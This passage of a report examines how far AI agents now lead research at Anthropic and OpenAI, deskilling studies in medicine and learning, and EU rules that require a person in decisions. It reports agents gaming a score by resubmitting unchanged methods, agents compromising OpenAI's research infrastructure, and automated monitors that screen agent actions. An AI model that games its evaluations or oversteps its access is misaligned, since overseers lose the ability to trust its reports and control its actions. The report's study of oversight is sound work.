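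Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated with staff on more than 90%, and none of the measured work reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* gives the starting point as 1% in March, which is consistent with the February figure.

Of these levels, only AL5 requires the AI to find the problem. A researcher might spend a week deciding that a cheaper training method deserves a test, then describe it to Claude in three sentences. If Claude writes the code, runs the test and reports the results two days later, the task fits AL4, although the researcher alone chose the question. The index mainly measures how far staff have delegated execution, so in principle it could show Claude leading all the work at a company where people still choose every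 question.

Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal work records, and it notes that its own models did the rating. Both choices could distort the result. If a researcher corrects Claude's plan in a conversation at her desk, the records may omit the correction and make the task look more independent than it was. A Claude model may also rate Claude's work too generously, or overlook what Claude overlooked. A constant bias would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the trend is more reliable than the level. Staff or outsiders could check the level by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's ratings.

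The index still improves on what Anthropic had before. In a February risk report, the company relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

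Outside evaluators may soon be able to check the new figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to embed people from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. Globaia (2026), an educational website, reports that METR already studied the company from inside between August and October and found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. This figure is second-hand, and a faster pace would not show who chose the experiments.

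### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This definition implies that someone has already defined the task before the system starts.

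By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. Until June, agents had worked less in total than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) observes that a few users seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. Researchers therefore differ widely in how much they delegate, which a company-wide average doesn't show.

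Agents often needed help with longer tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure counts any intervention, whether a researcher supplied a missing file name or told the agent that it was testing the wrong thing. It also covers only successful tasks, which OpenAI identified with an AI classifier.

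OpenAI writes that "people still set our research priorities". It says its staff also choose which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide on scaling up, pausing and releasing systems. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, starting with deciding what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of that output, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

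Counting tokens is a poor way to find out who decides. An instruction to abandon a project takes one line, while the code for the project may take thousands, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents made most of the plans. OpenAI could instead randomly sample a month's experiments and check who first proposed each one and who could have refused it.

### Two experiments on delegated research

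Two experiments published in August 2026 gave agents much more freedom than an intern has. The agents could measure their success with a score in only one of the experiments.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied alignment research, which tries to make models behave as people intend. Two of the three work with Anthropic. They asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce one fault at a time in a small model. One fault was sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

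The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. A model that improved from 60% to 80% on a test would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions before taking a root, so a method that produced no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall.

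The agents reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

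Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Luck also inflates the agents' result, which is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average, compared with about two points for the highest of four human ideas. The 28 researchers also may not represent the strongest in the field.

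Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took their questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent-written papers as conference reviewers would.

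They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all of the engineering. Most of the colleagues Kirgis surveyed beforehand had expected them to fail at that. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts.

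Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, had already answered the same questions their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Still, their verdicts were clear-cut, and nearly all the same failures recurred when one project was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

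### Choosing the question

People chose the questions in both experiments. Chen and colleagues picked the ten faults and the tests for each, and the researchers behind the NeurIPS papers wrote the questions for Kirgis's agents. OpenAI says its staff also choose the questions. Neither experiment let an agent choose its own question, so they do not show how well an agent would choose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes rapid progress on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later, but the researchers who wrote the papers had already chosen the questions.

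Choosing the tests also determines which problems agents work on. A benchmark, or standard test, is a proxy for the behaviour the laboratory cares about, much as removal from home was a proxy for danger to a child in Allegheny County. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models to justify one. Even if such a fault might become dangerous in a stronger model, agents have no score to improve until someone notices it and decides that it deserves a test.

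### Choosing the experiment

Agents have taken over more of this choice. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found similar results. But agents in both groups had read the same published literature, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison does not test whether human ideas help. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one approach that built on a 2023 paper, so earlier researchers had in effect already suggested where to look.

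Kirgis's agents proposed hypotheses much like those the original researchers had started with, but tested them on small datasets that the agents had made up or picked by hand. These datasets could not show whether the hypotheses were true. David Africa, one of the graders, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". On open questions, people still had to judge whether an experiment could answer the question.

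People can also limit in advance which experiments a model can choose. In another trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the behaviour of an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, but allowed it to create only training data, not new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting version of Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

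### Deciding what a result means

A score makes this choice easy if it measures the right thing and nobody manipulates it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise the score. The researchers excluded the cases they found, but they relied on another Claude model to detect cheating, and it may have missed some.

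Without a score, the agents drew conclusions that their evidence did not support. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human graders made later, but mixed them with minor ones. The human graders recognised which objections were fatal, while the agents treated them all as about equally important and responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the study. When outside AI reviewers disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient.

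### Deciding what to drop

Kirgis's two agents gave up good ideas too early and kept working on poor ones for too long. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after weak tests, and neither fundamentally changed course again. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

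A researcher who reads only the finished paper will not see the ideas the agent discarded on the first day. These ideas are like unopened reports at the invented hotline, except that the agent's log preserves them. A laboratory could therefore have people test a random sample of them properly.

People still make the largest decisions to stop. After discovering on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable class of models. The following week, the computing it allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by a further 59.2%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that reduction. OpenAI reports anecdotally that researchers found new uses for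 the freed computing.

### Approval of work that nobody can follow

These findings support two accounts of what is happening to researchers. The pessimistic one is that they increasingly approve work they cannot follow. At any one time in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. According to Mint, a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

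People therefore see one flagged transcript in 2,000, and software picks which one. They can read fifty a week carefully, so they need not rubber-stamp them. But like the perfect reviewer at the hotline, they cannot correct an error in a transcript they never see. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that even ordinary code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

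In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automating alignment research could go wrong even if the agents do not deliberately deceive anyone. Much of this research consists of vaguely defined tasks, and people are poor at judging the quality of the results. Agents could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a laboratory would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. Kirgis's graders did notice the errors, but the papers they graded were badly written and plainly weak. A more capable agent might make the same kind of mistake in a convincing paper.

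### Fewer choices, but larger ones

On the other account, researchers have given up the routine work and kept the choices that matter most. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search through many methods, and people refine the promising ones. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150, so it makes sense for agents to try 150 methods and for people to check whether the test measures the right thing. OpenAI's description of its researchers' role also fits this account.

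People who know the work well disagree about which account is right. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where some experts feared that people would lose their understanding of AI research, while others expected a mundane extension of existing tools. It also notes that the evidence depends on what companies choose to release. In an internal Anthropic study, some staff worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude's output, while others welcomed the chance to think at a higher level.

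The companies' figures don't show which account is right, because "a person supervises" fits both. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for the extent of automation and its effects, including whether oversight keeps up. One direct measure would be how often supervisors catch serious faults deliberately planted in agents' work. Companies could publish this alongside the share of work that AI leads. OpenAI already says the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

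The evidence is strongest for people's control over the question. Their control over the other choices depends on how well they know the subject. Kirgis's graders had spent months on the same questions themselves, so they knew which objections were fatal and what a proper experiment would have looked like. A researcher who hands a question to an agent on the first day does not do that work, and may lose the ability to judge the agent's work. A laboratory could preserve its researchers' knowledge by having people and agents work separately on a few of the same questions each year, though this would take up some of the time that agents save.

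## Whether reliance weakens judgement in people and institutions

Researchers who leave the groundwork of a study to an AI agent may lose the knowledge they need to judge the study. This worry is older than AI agents. In "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that machines take over routine work and leave people to handle the exceptions, even though routine work prepares people to handle them.

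Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a system now does the work that kept people in practice. To detect it, somebody has to measure how well people do without the system, and few employers do this. The most direct evidence comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

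Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days but not others, so the same 19 very experienced doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

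Finding adenomas in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients would be a serious loss. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors or different patients could also lower the detection rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but in her review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) says there are probably other differences. She also notes that the study does not report how long the doctors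 spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths.

Much of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Doctors who do unusually well in one period tend to do less well in the next, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started with the highest rates.

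A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured skill by counting the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
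|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well in the last phase as in the first. But a fall of about five points in either group would be within the margins of error. The less experienced doctors also had, on average, 17 months more practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss.

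The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. This is only partly reassuring for a hospital, because when its software breaks down, its doctors have to work unaided soon after using AI, as the Polish doctors did.

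There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, draws a reassuring conclusion from a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline over three years. But three years of extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill in that study too.

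Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting. Suppose that AI raises detection from 28% to 33% when it is on, and that relying on it lowers detection to 22% when it is off. Patients as a group are worse off only if the AI is off in more than 45% of examinations. A risk score is a harder case, because staff may need their own judgement most when the software is running but wrong, and nobody tells them when that is. Allegheny's screeners needed their own judgement when they saw faulty scores.

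### A randomised test with fractions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to work with or without a chatbot, so changes in patients or workload cannot explain their results. In the first of three experiments, participants solved 12 problems with fractions, such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 beside the problems, and the researchers had given it the solutions. They then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, while the others solved 74%. The AI group also skipped nearly twice as many.

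This comparison has a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with AI could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions, including those for failing an attention check, removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The group without AI therefore lost many of its weakest members before the final test.

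A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone without help at the start. The gap narrowed, with the AI group at 71% and the other group at 77%, but it was still larger than chance would usually produce. The AI group again skipped more problems (10% against 7%), though that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up sooner.

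How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison was not randomised, but the groups had done about equally well at the start. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which GPT-4 worsened pupils' later unaided results in mathematics, and a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

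The experiments took about 15 minutes, and participants faced no penalty for wrong answers. They also do not show that anyone lost a skill. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, and many of those with AI had not, so the gap may reflect missed practice. The difference between losing a skill and never developing it matters a great deal for an experienced doctor, but less for a new screener or a junior researcher, who will lack the skill if they never do the work.

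### Workers' accounts of their own thinking

Most of the evidence from workplaces is self-reported. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them, for instance by checking a fact elsewhere or rewriting a prompt. They were less likely to report critical thinking when they trusted the AI to do the task, and more likely when they trusted themselves to do it. They also said that thinking critically usually took less effort with AI than without it.

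None of this measures ability. A worker who accepts an AI's output without checking it may be careless, or may have learned that the AI handles this kind of task well. People are also bad at reporting when they have not thought something through. The survey gave participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, which helped them recognise it but may also have encouraged them to report it.

The survey is more useful as a description of how work changes. Participants spent less effort on gathering information and drafting, and more on checking the results and fitting them to the task. Microsoft Research later added that people may review output less critically when a task seems unimportant and more thoroughly when more is at stake. That is sensible as long as they can tell which tasks are important, but a clerk who sorts a thousand routine files may not know which one will lead to somebody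 losing a training place.

### Users who hand over their judgement

Chat logs show what people do, but only while they are talking to an AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs and conversations in which users handed over value judgements or personal decisions. The table summarises how the study graded the handovers.

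| Severity | Value judgements | Decisions and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally asks what the AI thinks is right | The user asks for advice but makes the decision |
| Moderate | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | The user regularly asks what to do and delegates some important decisions |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several areas of life |

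One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a scale of four levels, including "none", because a "severe" that should have been "moderate" counts as agreement.

Severe handovers of each kind occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 10,000 to 100,000 of each kind daily. Problems of at least moderate severity, including distorted beliefs, appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development.

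These figures measure the risk of harm rather than harm itself. Asking for moral advice can be reasonable, and Sharma and colleagues found signs in only about one conversation in 5,600 that the user had acted against their own values. Some users, for example, sent a message the AI had written and later regretted it because it did not sound like them. The true rate may be higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. The study covers consumers rather than officials at work, and because it looked at single conversations, it cannot show whether anyone's judgement got worse.

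Sharma and colleagues also separate deskilling from a loss of control over one's life. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill and little else. The loss matters when the person needs the skill to understand a situation or act on their own values. By that test, it matters if a screener can no longer read a family's records, because the screener needs that skill to understand the family's situation.

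### People with AI, and the better of the two

Institutions that keep a person working alongside software usually assume that the two together will do better than either alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues tested this assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments, most of them with systems that are now several generations old. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pairs tended to do worse when the task was to choose between options, and better when it was to create something, such as a text. They outperformed the better of the two when that was the person, but fell short of it when it was the AI. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the machine.

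Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, stresses that a tool's apparent benefit depends on whether the comparison is with unaided staff or with the best available arrangement, which could be the software alone or the staff alone. Staff who use a tool may do better than unaided staff but still worse than the software alone.

Newer studies suggest that the benefit also depends on who uses the tool. In Norway, AI helped the less experienced doctors find more polyps but made no significant difference for the experienced ones.

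The Polish data also suggest a problem with measuring the benefit of AI, which the older experiments could not show. Before the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the months afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so the AI seemed to help. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be chance. If it is real, the benefit measured in a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI may only make up for a loss that the software caused.

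### How an institution can lose what its staff know

An institution can also make worse decisions even when nobody in it has lost any skill. Hill describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. Each step is done competently, but a doubt that the analyst considered decisive may disappear along the way. Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition". The executive then approves the decision without the information needed to judge it, and with no indication that anything is missing.

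If each handover of a report has a 90% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat has a 73% chance of surviving three handovers and a 53% chance of surviving six. AI makes it easy to add handovers, such as a summary, a summary of summaries and a slide. But a short text can make the most important caveat easier to find than a long report does. Hill offers a theory without original data, and civil servants were losing caveats in briefings long before they had language models. A company could test the theory by putting a doubt serious enough to change the decision into a few practice reports, then asking the executives who approve them what could go wrong.

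### *Gradual Disempowerment*, premise by premise

Two broader arguments hold that AI could damage institutions themselves. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the first in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in 2025. They do not assume that an AI system rebels or seizes power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people control them openly, through votes and purchases, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, enforce orders and create culture.
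2. AI will become able to do more and more of this work, often better or more cheaply.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to use it, even if the people in charge would rather not, because those who hold back will fall behind.
4. As institutions need people less, people lose the influence that came from being needed. Votes and purchases lose force too, since they depend on income, independent information and officials who carry out what voters decide.
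5. A loss in one area weakens the others. Economic power shapes politics and culture, for instance, so people may lose the means to reverse the process.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control over their societies through a series of individually reasonable steps.

It is plausible that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government whose officials find its plans outrageous must at present persuade or replace many of them, and strikes work because employers need the strikers. Political scientists have made a similar argument about oil states, whose rulers can live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. But Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. Many countries also look after pensioners and severely disabled people who will never work again. Kulveit's side can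 answer that the state still needs these people's relatives and fellow voters. The dispute is therefore about whether votes and courts would keep their power if almost nobody's work were needed, which no country has tried.

Competition may start to weaken the influence of human values on work before AI replaces anyone. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people working alone to lose first to people working with AI. If the values these teams express drift from those of their human members, but the teams still win because they are faster, important work will reflect human values less even though people still do it. The employer may be unable to correct this because the vendor controls the model's training, as Park notes.

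The weakest step in the argument is the one from losing influence to losing it permanently. People who notice that their institutions no longer serve them can pass laws, found competitors or refuse to cooperate, and the loss would be permanent only if they failed at all of these for a long time. The argument includes reasons why each would become harder, but no estimate of how much harder.

### Expertise and the habit of objecting

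The second argument is about institutions themselves. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the American law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that the legal system, universities and the free press last because they can adapt. People in them have roles and responsibilities, learn from one another and can challenge decisions through accepted procedures, so the institution can change without losing its legitimacy.

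Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages judgement in institutions in three ways. It erodes expertise, because people who hand over a task stop developing the knowledge behind it. It cuts decision-making short, because a finished answer removes occasions to ask why. And it isolates people, because they consult a system instead of a colleague. Hartzog and Silbey think these effects result from how AI systems work, so they do not expect careful use to prevent them.

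This argument applies even if nobody loses a job. A newspaper could keep all its editors and still decline if they stopped arguing about which stories to run. The argument also explains why skill is not enough, since the humanities endowment's acting chair recognised the bad rationales but believed the decision was no longer his.

The point about objections seems stronger to me than the prediction of destruction. An institution needs critics in order to adapt to criticism, and a person who did not write a draft or discuss a case has less basis for criticising it. But the essay makes a sweeping claim about many different institutions and tools. Colorado's child-protection teams were required to discuss each family, and they seem to have made better decisions with a score, which suggests that the design of the work matters as well as the technology.

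### Four replies

Institutions often judged badly before they had AI. The Dutch grants officers treated women unfairly, and experts rarely beat formulas in Grove's comparison. Many officials had also lost the habit of objecting decades before language models. A fair test would compare today's institutions with how they actually worked before AI, not with a good newspaper or court at its best. AI could improve matters, but it may not, since a poor institution can also get worse.

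Using AI can shift doctors' skills as well as erode them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a reply to the Polish study of the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI may give less attention to spotting growths and more to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what they find. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. In a letter published alongside theirs, two Israeli doctors are less optimistic. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on, and fear that doctors wait for its marks instead of searching. Budzyń and his colleagues responded that the Polish study, which they conducted, was meant to generate hypotheses and that only better trials could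 settle the matter.

Competition and law can also limit reliance. Zhou reports that her endoscopy unit at Stanford tried detection software for three months, found no significant improvement and stopped using it. The unit could do this because it measured detection rates. Customers often reward what feels helpful instead. In Sharma and colleagues' feedback data, users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of the kinds the study looked for. A family dealing with a child-protection agency cannot switch to a competitor. Courts have stopped some practices, but usually after the harm was done, and only where somebody had enough information to sue.

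Nobody has shown that weaker individuals add up to weaker institutions. Suppose five reviewers independently read a file, and each has a 50% chance of noticing an error. At least one of them will notice it 97% of the time. If reliance on AI cuts each reviewer's chance to 40%, the group still notices the error 92% of the time. But if all five read the same AI summary instead of the file, and the summary leaves out the error, they will all miss it, however skilled they are. An institution's judgement therefore depends on how independent its reviewers are as well as how skilled they are, and we can't learn how independent they are from studies of individual doctors or students.

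### Observations that would support each side

| Question | Evidence of lasting damage | Evidence of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Do individuals lose skills? | Unaided performance falls during months of AI use and does not recover with practice | It holds up or soon recovers, and people improve at the work they moved to |
| Do institutions still catch errors? | Staff catch fewer planted errors each year, above all recruits who never worked without AI | Catch rates hold up, including among recruits |
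| Do people still object? | Objections become rarer although errors do not, or managers stop acting on them | Staff object as often as before, and their objections change decisions |
| Do people keep their influence? | Groups whose work AI replaces lose services and legal protection, and elections stop reversing this | Such groups keep winning budgets and court cases after employers no longer need them |

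Hospitals could answer the question about skills within a few years. Budzyń's team has called for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work both with and without AI, in random order. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect is much harder to study, because it would be slow, and a decade without visible decline would not refute them. Their argument would be easier to test if they named a group of workers whom AI is likely to replace soon and said in advance what they expect that group to lose, and by when.

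Institutions can collect evidence on the smaller questions before the largest one is answered. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. A child-protection agency could do the same by having screeners assess a few reports a week before they see the algorithm's score. This would keep the screeners in practice, and after a year the agency would know whether their unaided judgement was getting worse.

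## Laws that require a person in the decision

A child-protection agency can choose whether to keep its screeners in practice by having them assess some reports without the score. Some laws, however, require a person to take part in certain decisions. The EU has three such laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive. California adopted a fourth on 30 September 2026. All four rely on that person to notice when the software is wrong. They differ in whether they cover the ranking of cases and the allocation of work, or only a final decision about someone, such as a dismissal.

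### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Withdrawing a benefit has a legal effect. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

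Article 22 allows three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary or if the person explicitly consents. In both cases it must grant the rights that Foodinho failed to give its riders, including human intervention on request. A country may also authorise automated decisions by law. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article does not require them to include a human reviewer.

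Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, organisations could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. EU data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines of 2018, under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement and the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer likewise points to the GDPR's demand for "meaningful" involvement. But an official with full authority to change decisions might still formally meet these requirements with only forty seconds to review each file. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both EU laws do too little about the quality of oversight and about how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

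### A credit score that was itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. After a lender turned down an applicant known in the case as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

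The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

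As the Austrian dispute over jobseekers' scores showed, a person's formal approval no longer settles whether a decision counts as automated. The Court gave no percentage for how often a lender must follow the score for the rule to apply. "Almost all cases" is clearly enough, but a lender that refuses 80% of low-scoring applicants could win or lose. That refusal rate is also as ambiguous as a low override rate.

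### The same reasoning applied to a queue

The court ruled on one applicant's score and did not discuss queues, but we can still apply its reasoning to the invented hotline if we imagine that the hotline is in an EU country.

A reviewer reads the 200 highest-ranked of the 1,000 reports and decides what happens to them. Staff leave the other 800 unopened, so those outcomes are automated, and the score determines them even more completely than SCHUFA's score determined whether an applicant got a loan.

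The agency's budget determines how many reports staff open, and the score determines which ones. The agency could point out that staff might have reached the report in 600th place in a quiet week, but it would be only half right to say that its budget, not its software, left those reports unopened.

It is harder to say whether leaving a report unopened is a decision at all. The agency could argue that it has not yet decided anything about the child. The Court's concern about gaps in protection counts against that argument, because an agency could otherwise avoid Article 22 by never finishing a decision.

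The effect must also be significant. A court can recognise the loss to a jobseeker whose score rules out an expensive course, or to a rider whose score leaves only the quiet hours. Sending a warehouse worker down one aisle instead of another usually causes no such loss. Whether a delay is significant depends on what the person is waiting for. Someone can lose their home during a two-week wait for rent support, though the same wait for a training place may not matter much.

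Even if a court accepted all of this, the agency could keep its queue if a legislature authorised it and required safeguards, such as checking a random sample of the unopened reports. More immediately, the agency would have to tell people about the automated decision and give them meaningful information about the logic involved, as the GDPR requires for decisions covered by Article 22. People far down the queue could then find out that software had ranked them, which at present they may never learn.

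### The overseer in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates types of AI system rather than individual decisions. It classifies a system as high-risk if its intended use appears on a list in the Act. For employment, the list covers hiring, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring. It also covers allocating tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics".

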